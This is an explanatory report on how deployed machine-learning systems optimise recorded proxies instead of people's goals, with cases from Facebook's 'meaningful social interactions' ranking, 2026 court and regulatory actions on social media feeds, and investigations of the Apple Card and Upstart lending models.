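# Where deployed machine-learning systems optimise the wrong thing: evidence from recommendation, credit and diagnosis

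## What a model is trained to predict and what people want from it

Most systems that rank social media posts, score loan applicants or assess patients use supervised learning, a branch of machine learning. Engineers collect past cases and their outcomes, and a program searches for a rule that links the two. The rule then scores new cases. The outcome has to be something already on record, such as a click, a missed payment or a hospital bill. People usually want something else from the system, such as a feed worth their time, a loan that leaves them better off or an illness found early. A system can therefore keep getting better at predicting the recorded outcome while the people it serves are no better off, or even worse off. Researchers and official investigators have examined such cases in all three fields, using evidence that ranges from company records to randomised trials.

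### From past cases to a decision

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) introduces prediction with the task of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. Given counts of males and females for each number of rings, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes is to guess the more common sex for that number. For these snails, that means guessing male up to eight rings and female from nine. The rule still makes many mistakes because rings carry little information about sex, but no other rule based on rings alone makes fewer.

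A credit or medical model differs from this mainly in scale. It has many inputs, and nobody can count the whole population, so engineers fit the rule to a sample (training) and check it on fresh cases from the same source (testing). The model's target is the recorded outcome it learns to predict. The loss function is the formula that scores the model's errors during training and sets how much each kind of error counts. For the snails, every wrong guess counts as one. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe training as gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers to lower the value of such a formula.

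Rudner and Toner treat "loss function" and "objective function" as roughly equivalent. For deployed systems, it helps to use "objective" more broadly, to mean any quantity that engineers build a system to maximise or minimise, in training or in use. A feed's ranking score is an objective in this sense, even if no model was trained with it as a loss function.

A trained model produces a score, which still has to be turned into a decision. A model may estimate an applicant's chance of default at 7%, but whether the applicant is approved depends on a cut-off that somebody chose. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) separates the prediction task (the mapping from inputs to target) from the problem formulation, which also covers how predictions become decisions.

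In symbols, with training on the left and people's wishes on the right:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(f(X),\,Y)\,\big] \qquad \text{against} \qquad \min \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,c(d(f(X)),\,G)\,\big]$$

Here X is the data the system has about a case, and f is the rule that turns X into a score. Training picks the rule with the smallest average penalty ℓ when its scores are compared with the recorded target Y. People care instead about the average cost c of the decisions d that follow from those scores, judged against an unrecorded goal G. G does not appear in the training objective, so no amount of training on Y can correct for its absence. Y is a proxy for G, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about.

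Researchers have several names for the difference between Y and G. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) calls it the construct gap. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "target variable bias", meaning a systematic difference between the outcome that human experts care about and its imperfect record. A systematic difference stays in the model however much data it gets, unlike random recording errors, which tend to average out over many cases.

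### Feeds, loans and diagnoses

A social media feed combines many predictions. When Twitter published part of its code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explained the core of the ranking. Models estimate the probability that a user will take each of several actions on a post, and the system multiplies each probability by a weight and ranks the post by the sum. Such actions (clicks, likes, comments, shares, viewing time) are usually called engagement. X, as Twitter is now called, describes its 2026 system as having the same structure. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists the weights for mid-August 2026: 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* adds the negative weights,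 including −234 for reporting a post and −31 for blocking.

In an invented example, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. A post with a 20% chance of a like but only a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and ranks lower. If there is also a 0.1% chance that the user reports the first post, its score falls by 0.234, to −0.084. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the weights, which people at the company set. But the weights are only part of the system. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the models that predict whether a post breaks its rules, and that it plans regular updates to the published code.

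A lender's model has a simpler target. The lender marks each of its old loans as defaulted or not within a set period, then trains a model to estimate a new applicant's probability of default. Applicants whose estimated probability is below a cut-off get the loan, or a better rate. The lender has to decide how late a payment must be to count as a default and how long to keep watching. A borrower who falls behind a month after the period ends enters the data as a success, and so does one who repaid by skipping rent. The lender also learns outcomes only for the people it approved, a gap that statisticians call selective labels.

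Diagnostic models get their labels from doctors or from insurance claims. If the label is a radiologist's written finding, the model learns to predict what radiologists write, so it also learns to miss what they tend to miss. If the label comes from claims, the model learns to predict who will generate spending; Guerdan and colleagues give the cost of care as a typical stand-in for a patient's "healthcare need". *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that developers consider what their labels are supposed to reflect, but seldom how that differs from what patients and clinicians want to know. Often nobody could record what they want to know even in principle, such as whether a treated patient would have recovered without the treatment.

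### An accurate model with the wrong ranking

In an invented example, a lender tests its model by lending $1,000 to each of 400 applicants, who fall into four groups of 100. The model predicts how many people in each group will default within two years. A follow-up study then estimates how much better or worse off each group's borrowers are, on average, than similar people who got no loan. The average includes borrowers who defaulted.

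| Group | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Average effect on a borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | −$50 |
| B | 4 | 5 | $0 |
| C | 8 | 8 | +$300 |
| D | 12 | 11 | +$400 |

The predictions are never off by more than one default in a hundred, and the order of risk is correct. The following year the lender has money for only half as many loans, so it follows the model and lends to people like those in A and B. If the pattern holds, it has 7 defaults, and its borrowers end up $5,000 worse off in total. Lending to people like those in C and D would have brought 19 defaults and left borrowers $70,000 better off. For anyone who wants loans to help borrowers, the ranking is reversed, and predicting default more accurately would not fix it. The ranking still suits the lender, because lending to C and D would have cost it up to $12,000 more in lost principal, and none of the borrowers'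 gain would have appeared in its accounts.

This is a mismatch: the system does well on its objective and worse on what the people concerned want from it.

### Four ways a mismatch arises

In the loan example, the target differs from the goal. This difference does most harm when it is larger for some people than for others. The result is label choice bias, which is systematic error for a group because the target represents the goal less well in that group. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) propose a test for this in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*. Take people with the same score from two groups and compare their average on the goal. If the averages differ even though the model predicts the target as well as possible for both groups, the target is a biased proxy. Fitting a separate model to each group is a standard way to make predictions fairer, but with a biased target it can introduce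 the unfairness it was meant to remove. A proxy may also get worse in use, because measures tend to become less reliable once people try to optimise them (Goodhart's law).

A model can also be trained to predict the right target but rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the target in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose the diagnoses on file are correct, but a hospital sent its sickest patients to one scanner. A model that recognises that scanner's images will do well in training, and also in testing, because the usual test uses new cases from the same source, including that scanner. The failure becomes apparent when another hospital installs the model.

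A model can also have the right target but weigh its errors wrongly. If 10 patients in 1,000 have a tumour, a model that declares everyone healthy is right 99% of the time but useless. The fault lies in a loss function that counts a missed tumour the same as a needless second scan. Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and p is the probability of a tumour. Calling the patient back is then the better choice whenever 50p is greater than 1 − p, which means whenever p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A clinic that acts only above 50% would send home nearly everyone it ought to recall. This mismatch is often the easiest to repair, because a clinic with sound probabilities can move the cut-off without retraining the model. It is harder to agree on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. X's weights contain a similar judgement, since one predicted report cancels 468 predicted likes.

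Finally, the objective may leave out something that people care about. Rudner and Toner give the example of a robot that has to carry a mug across a room. Its designer also wants it not to break anything, but the objective doesn't discourage breakages unless it includes a term for them. In lending and medicine, the missing term is often fairness between groups. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* calls this problem "omitted payoff bias", meaning that the recorded outcome covers only part of what the decision is for.

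Real cases do not always fit a single category. A feed that fills up with quarrels may have the wrong target (replies instead of worthwhile reading), or a tolerable target that lacks a term for the quality of the argument. The distinction still matters because the repairs have little in common. A model that relies on a shortcut will still do so with a better label, and changing the cut-off does not add a missing term.

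### Whose goal

G has so far stood for "what people want", but different people want different things from the same system. In the loan table, the firm wants repayment, the borrower wants to be better off, and the public may want credit to reach people whom banks have turned away. An insurer and a patient can also disagree about what a risk score is for. It therefore means very little to say that a system fails "human values" without specifying whose values, and about what. Much of the technical writing assumes an answer without discussion. Rudner and Toner, for instance, compare the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer wrote down) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). This scheme is useful for engineers, but a lender that wants only repayment, and gets it, meets all three specifications whatever happens to the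 borrowers.

A person's behaviour and their stated wishes can give a system two different goals. Revealed preference is what someone seems to want, judging by what they do, while stated preference is what they say they want when asked. Feeds rely almost entirely on revealed preference. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* describes a study in which X users reported their values and researchers then looked at the posts they saw. Posts from accounts the users had chosen to follow reflected those values. Overall, though, the values in the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify correlated negatively with the users' own. This may be partly because angry replies are counted along with other replies. The users' behaviour may still reflect a real preference, since some people enjoy an argument and would not say so on a form. People who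 answer surveys may also describe themselves as they would like to be.

### When a case counts as documented

A plausible complaint about an algorithm counts as a documented mismatch only if the system's objective is known, the goal has been measured independently of the target, and there is a measured gap between the two.

A bad outcome is weak evidence of a wrong objective unless the objective itself is known. Rudner and Toner point out that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm, because its owner has bad intentions or because something unrelated breaks. The independent measure is the easiest requirement for developers to skip, but Mhasawade and colleagues show that evaluators who check a model against the proxy can miss serious unfairness with respect to the real goal. The invented lender would have passed any audit of its default predictions. Without a measured gap,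 no one can tell a large failure from a trivial one.

The X study meets this standard fairly well. The weights are public, the survey of values is independent of engagement, and the negative correlation is a measured gap, though one can dispute whether a list of values is the right goal for a feed. A much-cited case from hiring meets it less well. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the CVs of people it had hired before. Its engineers found that the tool marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". In Rudner and Toner's account, the objective and the bias are clear, but there is no separate measure of which applicants were good, and it is uncertain how far Amazon used the tool in practice. The extent of use matters for any case, since a fault that engineers catch in testing has not yet kept an applicant from getting a job.

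## Company records and court evidence on social media feeds

In January 2018 Facebook changed the objective of its News Feed, the ranked stream of posts users see on opening the site. By 2021 Facebook had nearly three billion users, who spent most of their time on the site in the feed. Outsiders know a good deal about the change because the whistleblower Frances Haugen, a product manager, gave Congress a large set of internal documents in 2021. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, written for The Wall Street Journal, Hagey and Horwitz reconstructed the story from company memos and training videos.

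### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change was for users' well-being. He cited research suggesting that passive consumption, especially of video, was worse for people than interacting with others. Product managers' goal changed from helping people find relevant content to getting them to interact more with friends and family. Zuckerberg presented this as a sacrifice and predicted that time on Facebook and some measures of engagement would fall.

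The company's memos record a second motive, which Facebook publicised much less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and for years users had been writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. They never established why the numbers were falling, though they suspected the growing share of professionally made content. Facebook wanted the new ranking to reverse the decline. The two aims are compatible, and one employee cited both in a training video, saying that the company had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But a count of comments can only show whether engagement has recovered, not whether users feel better.

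Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and gave points to each kind of response. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction (an emoji such as "love" or "angry"), a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The feed favoured posts likely to produce more of this interaction.

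In an invented and simplified example, the system expects two posts to draw the following responses.

| Post | Likes (1 point) | Reactions (5) | Plain reshares (5) | Significant comments (30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family photo | 60 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 130 |
| Article attacking a politician | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 230 |

The article ranks first, although the photo would draw almost three times as many responses (69 against 24). Six comments supply 180 of the article's 230 points, and they count the same whether they are thoughtful or abusive. If a multiplier doubled the points for responses between friends, and only the photo's responses came from friends, the photo would rank first with 260 points to the article's 230.

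### What Facebook's staff found

The change worked for the business. In tests from August 2018, comments were falling more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Time spent on Facebook went down, as Zuckerberg had predicted, so the new feed was not simply maximising minutes.

That summer Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. These surveys are the closest thing in the record to an independent measure of the goal, because they collected opinions instead of counting clicks. But they are fairly weak evidence about the ranking change alone, because Hagey and Horwitz give no figure for the decline, and users' opinions of Facebook may have been falling anyway amid criticism over Russian election interference.

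Part of the change improved feeds. According to one memo, content shared by close connections was more trustworthy, and users found it more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. In Hagey and Horwitz's account, the harm from the weight on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit. Company researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

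Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook in autumn 2018 that the most divisive posts were the ones going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. The list drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care struggled. Peretti was not a neutral witness, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists cited his complaint in a memo that warned of "unhealthy side effects" for politics and news.

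In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%, a shift the team attributed to the algorithm. Spanish parties had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Long comments may once have been a fair sign that a post mattered to people, but, as Goodhart's law would predict, they became a worse sign once parties and publishers wrote posts to attract them.

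The evidence for that shift comes largely from the parties, who may have found it convenient to blame Facebook for their own tone. Constella Intelligence, an outside digital risk firm, found that the percentage of insults and threats on Spanish public pages about political and social debate rose by 43% in 15 months. This is weak evidence about ranking, because the count began before the ranking change and after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which could account for much of the rise.

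### The angry reaction and "downstream" sharing

Facebook's staff proposed repairs, and two are especially informative because the company tested their effects. One of these concerned the angry emoji. Nieman Lab (2021), drawing on a Washington Post investigation of the leaked documents, reports that an employee had asked whether weighting reactions five times as heavily as likes would fill the feed with controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

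Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. However, the cut would not stop every quarrelsome post from ranking well. If four of the article's six reactions in the example above were angry, the article would lose only 20 points and would still score higher than the photo because of its comments.

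Demoting individual posts was less reliable. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered bad, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to reach the top of the feed.

The other repair concerned what staff called "downstream MSI". When scoring a post for one user, the system also factored in how likely people further along a chain of reshares were to comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore rise in someone's feed because it was likely to start an argument among strangers. In early tests, giving this component less weight for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

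Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other content. According to her memo of April 2020, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was a "material tradeoff with MSI impact". He was judging the change by the measure whose side effects it was supposed to correct. If downstream sharing produced a lot of comments, removing it would lower that measure, even if users benefited. In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests of a feed that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics the downsides of engagement measures had come to outweigh the benefits.

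### Facebook's reply and the limits of the leaked files

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Backstrom said that people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to find and reduce such problems. Neither reply contradicts the point values or the staff's findings. The documents are good evidence of what Facebook optimised, which side effects its researchers reported and what its managers did about them. They do not establish the accusation Stone was answering, or even that the 2018 change made users in general less healthy or countries more divided.

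The public has also seen only some of the files. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin released 37 of them for Gizmodo after reviewing and redacting them with independent experts. They withheld two notes in a series explaining MSI because the notes contained sensitive information about Meta, Facebook's parent company. The titles and descriptions of other files show that staff kept revising the measure, so the point values describe a formula that changed over time. One file, for instance, sets out a plan to stop counting engagement bait, bullying and spammy comments.

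A leaked document may also express only its author's view. In a presentation from May 2018 called "Is Ranking Good?", an employee argued that ranking leaves almost no drawback to keeping weak friendships, because users seldom see posts from people they share no interests with. As a result, the employee said, friendship on Facebook means less and people share less about their own lives. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. The employee also called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", because people use Facebook less as soon as ranking is switched off. But usage is a form of engagement, so a drop in usage can't show whether ranking is good for users.

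### The Los Angeles and New Mexico cases

Courts can force companies to produce evidence and let the other side challenge it, but most of the argument in the 2026 trials was about features other than ranking. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), her lawyers avoided this protection by focusing on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

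Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* lists recommendations, endless scrolling and notifications among the features that the woman in the case blamed. But the court repeatedly instructed jurors not to consider content, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*, so they could hardly have found that a feed selected the wrong posts. Judge Carolyn Kuhl also separated design from content when she refused a new trial in June. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the woman regardless of any content she found there.

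The verdict is about one person, so it doesn't establish how often such harm occurs. Meta argues that teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on a single app. The company filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube had also appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The damages are small for companies of this size, but more than 3,300 related cases were pending in California's state courts when Kuhl ruled.

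In the first of two phases of New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found on 24 March that the company had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading the public about the risks of its platforms to young users. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million (KANW, *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). The verdict concerns Meta's public claims about safety, which could be misleading whatever its ranking system optimises.

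The second phase dealt more directly with the feed. Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, heard three weeks of testimony on whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers public health or safety. On 6 August he ruled that they were and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm to the state's young people. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that his reasons included addictive algorithms and an environment that helped predators reach children. But he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, as reasons he could not order Meta to change its algorithm or restrain infinite scroll and autoplay.

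The measures the judge did order do not change how Meta's feeds select and rank posts. Users under 18 in New Mexico are limited to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and Meta must display warnings and restrict its chatbots. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) also reports limits on notifications and tighter controls on contact between adults and minors, under a decree that lasts five years. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures and that nobody yet knows how well they would protect young people's mental health. Meta argued at trial that it had not interfered with any public right, such as access to clean air, and that the state's young people also use other platforms. It said it would appeal.

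### California's law on personalised feeds

California has tried to regulate ranking directly. Its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, known as SB 976, bars platforms from showing an "addictive feed" to anyone they know to be a minor unless a parent consents. The law defines such a feed as one that recommends or prioritises users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device. Platforms must also let parents limit their child's time on such feeds, with a default limit of one hour a day. By January 2027, platforms must assess whether users are minors.

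Meta, TikTok and Google asked a federal court to block the provisions on personalised feeds, arguing that choosing posts for a user is a form of speech. Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused on 5 August in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). To show that their feeds were expressive, the companies had argued that employees make many human choices in building them. One of those choices, in Davila's summary, was to make maximising user engagement an objective.

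Davila was not persuaded that this made the feeds speech. He reasoned that the algorithms predict what will keep someone engaged without understanding the content, so a feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, recounts Davila's example of cat videos, which a platform recommends because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because its executives think cats are good. Davila wrote that a decision to bar posts about self-harm is different because it involves a value judgement.

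California's legislature called the feeds addictive, which implies that what teenagers watch can differ from what is good for them. The comparison with a mirror fits poorly with that reasoning, because if engagement simply reflected young people's interests, it would be hard to see what was wrong with the feed. Davila did not have to resolve this, because he decided only that the companies had not shown they were likely to win on free speech. His order is therefore not a finding that engagement ranking harms anyone.

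The law also restricts the data that a feed uses, not its objective. It seems to allow a feed that shows every user the same list of the country's most argued-over posts, but it would probably require a parent's consent for a personalised feed built to show teenagers what they had rated as worth their time.

The companies have appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In August Davila refused to suspend the provisions during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would irreparably harm them, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The platforms then petitioned for relief again. Meta said that without it the company would have to "fundamentally transform its services", as quoted in MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026). In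 September the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined two other organisations in a brief against the law. They argue that the law violates teenagers' own right to receive speech, in addition to any right of the platforms, as Mackey explains in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (2026).

### The European Commission's case against TikTok

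The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has made the most direct official accusation about a ranking objective. It has been investigating TikTok since February 2024 under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Its preliminary findings in February 2026 concerned infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. On 6 November it issued separate preliminary findings about the recommender behind TikTok's "For You" feed. NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes* says these concern what the algorithm shows people once it has learned their interests, not how TikTok keeps them scrolling.

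According to the Commission, TikTok's system treats repeated watching or liking as a sign of interest and recommends more of the same, even when the videos are about weight loss, sadness or isolation. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but the Commission says pressing it may not change the feed enough. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*, the reason given is that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of users' stated wish to see less of something. If that is right, TikTok records both revealed and stated preferences but gives priority to the revealed ones.

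The Commission's suggested remedy also goes further than anything in the New Mexico order. The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences and to test the algorithm regularly, and it suggests TikTok could stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations. YouTube did the opposite in 2012, when it made watch time a central measure.

TikTok says that the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users have direct control over what they see. The Commission says only that repeated exposure to such videos "may" seriously affect well-being. Part of its case is that TikTok did not assess the risk adequately, which it could prove without showing how many users were harmed. According to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor", míní EK*, TikTok can now examine the investigation file and reply in writing, while the European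 Board for Digital Services gives its view. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

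## Official investigations of lending models

Officials investigating lending models in the United States have mostly examined whether a model is unfair to a protected group, such as women or Black applicants, and seldom whether the loans help borrowers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which dates from the 1970s, bars lenders from considering sex, race and several other characteristics. Intentionally using one of these characteristics is called disparate treatment. A policy has a disparate impact if it produces unequal outcomes without mentioning the characteristic, and this can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. A model trained to predict repayment can easily have this effect, because incomes and credit histories differ between groups.

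### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, and Goldman Sachs decided who got a card and on what terms. That November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. An Apple co-founder said he had also received far better terms than his wife. Within days the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

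For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services examined several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. A regression can estimate how far outcomes differ between groups when other recorded factors are equal. The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether intentional or through disparate impact.

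The department also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator. In every case, the bank could point to lawful factors such as credit score, income, debts or missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances typically had different credit records. For example, only one might be named on the mortgage, or one might have several cards and the other only one. The couples regarded their money as shared, but the bank scored each person separately. Customers thought the result was unfair, but the department did not find it unlawful.

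This negative finding deserves weight because the data ran from the card's launch to the first complaints, covering decisions the bank made before it came under scrutiny, and a sample of that size would probably have revealed a large difference between similar men and women. But comparing people with equivalent credit characteristics leaves out any inequality in the characteristics themselves. If a woman has a thin credit record because the mortgage is in her husband's name, her lower limit would not count as a disparity in this comparison. The department published neither the variables in its regression nor the estimates, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what it held equal.

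The department warned that lawful credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination. For example, payday lenders do not usually report repaid loans, but unpaid ones often appear in credit records. A borrower who relies on such loans can therefore damage their credit score but has little chance to improve it.

The department did find faults in customer service. The law required the bank to explain refusals but not low limits, and new cardholders had to wait six months before appealing. The bank dropped the waiting period after the complaints.

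### How to look for a less discriminatory model

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes the three-step legal test for disparate impact. The first step is to determine whether a model has a disproportionately bad effect on a protected group. If it does, the lender must show that the model serves a legitimate business need. The last step is to look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that still serves that need but does less harm to the group. In court, the plaintiffs must show that such an alternative exists.

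The usual measure of disparity in approvals is the adverse impact ratio, the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. Relman Colfax, a law firm, investigated further when the ratio was below 0.90. Employment cases often use 0.80, but the firm argued for a stricter threshold because an automated model is easier to adjust and test than most hiring procedures. The firm did not control for credit characteristics when measuring disparity, because a fairer model may exist even if every input is legitimate.

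In an invented example, a lender trains three models on the same past loans and tests each on 1,000 other past loans. It then applies the models to 100 white and 100 Black applicants. Every model approves 50 of the white applicants.

| Model | Wrong predictions per 1,000 loans | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| K (in use) | 100 | 40 | 0.80 |
| L | 102 | 44 | 0.88 |
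| M | 112 | 47 | 0.94 |

If the lender wants only to minimise wrong predictions, it keeps K, whatever the approval gap. To add the missing fairness term to its objective, it could minimise

$$E + \lambda\,(100 - R)$$

Here E is the number of wrong predictions, R is the adverse impact ratio as a percentage, and λ is the number of extra errors the lender would accept to raise R by one percentage point. If λ is 0, the lender still chooses K. If λ is 1, the three models score 120, 114 and 118, so the lender chooses L. If λ is 3, they score 160, 138 and 130, so the lender chooses M. Only the weight on fairness changes between these cases, not the data or the models.

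The legal test limits lost accuracy instead of weighting it. The lender should use the model with the smallest gap among those that serve the business well enough. That model is L if five extra errors per 1,000 loans are acceptable, but the lender can keep K if no extra errors are. The dispute over Upstart's model was largely about how to set this limit.

### Upstart and the price of accuracy

Upstart runs a platform that assesses and prices personal loans for banks and investors, using applicants' education as well as ordinary credit data. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly minority students paid more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. In December Upstart, the advocacy group and a civil rights organisation agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.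 The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), required the monitor to look for alternatives that would maintain the model's predictiveness.

Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and used graduates' incomes instead. It adjusted the figures so that minority-serving colleges as a group equalled the rest. The monitor tested only the revised model and did not measure the effect of these changes, so its reports can't settle whether the original accusation was right.

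Upstart's model predicts whether a borrower will default and whether they will repay early. Early repayment reduces the interest investors earn. The system turns these predictions into an interest rate and declines the applicant if the rate is above every eligible lender's maximum. Lenders seldom know applicants' race, so the monitor estimated it from surnames and places of residence. It found that Black applicants' approval ratio was below 0.90. It found no single input that acted as a close substitute for race, but its method could not detect combinations of inputs that might.

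The monitor then searched for alternatives by retraining the model many times with different combinations of inputs and training settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares two of the resulting models with the one Upstart was using. The error points come from Upstart's own accuracy measure, on which lower is better.

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
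|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Black applicants' approval ratio | Higher | Higher, reaching at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee for each accepted loan, so either alternative would have raised its direct income, while its partners bore the expected loss. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing predictions were exactly right, although the monitor knew they were not. Its tests suggested that the model predicted too many defaults.

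To decide whether Model 2 was accurate enough, the monitor measured how much the existing model's error varied between test samples. On fresh samples, the average error would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it deployed the model, so the monitor argued that an alternative within the same range could serve the business equally well. Model 2 was within that range, but Model 4 was not.

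Upstart compared the two models on the same samples, which is a more sensitive test because a sample full of unpredictable borrowers raises both models' error but leaves the difference between them fairly stable. A model can therefore be reliably five points worse than another even if its own error varies by ten points between samples. Upstart said its business depended on the most accurate predictions possible, since lenders and investors might otherwise take their money elsewhere.

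Upstart's method is better for telling which model is more accurate, but it does not show whether the difference matters. The monitor had some evidence on that question. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used for training but only 0.4 points worse on loans from a later period. This result is only suggestive, because the experiment used a simplified model and some information from the later loans had influenced the choice of inputs. The monitor also found that Model 2 predicted default essentially as well as the existing model, so the accuracy it lost was probably in predicting early repayment, which affects investors' returns but is little indication of whether a borrower can afford the loan.

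The estimated 3.6% fall in profit is still a reason for caution, since a small loss on every pool of loans can add up even if it is hard to detect in one sample. But the monitor had a strong objection to requiring fairer models to be equally accurate. Upstart had optimised its existing model for the measure used in the comparison, so almost any fairer model would look slightly worse. Under that rule, a lender could search diligently for fairer models and hardly ever adopt one.

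No court has decided between the two positions. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so Models 2 and 4 remained test models. The final report in 2024 recorded an impasse, though Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. Upstart also offered its own method of finding alternatives, which the monitor did not validate. Upstart told National Mortgage News that the approval gap was an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequity (*Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*).

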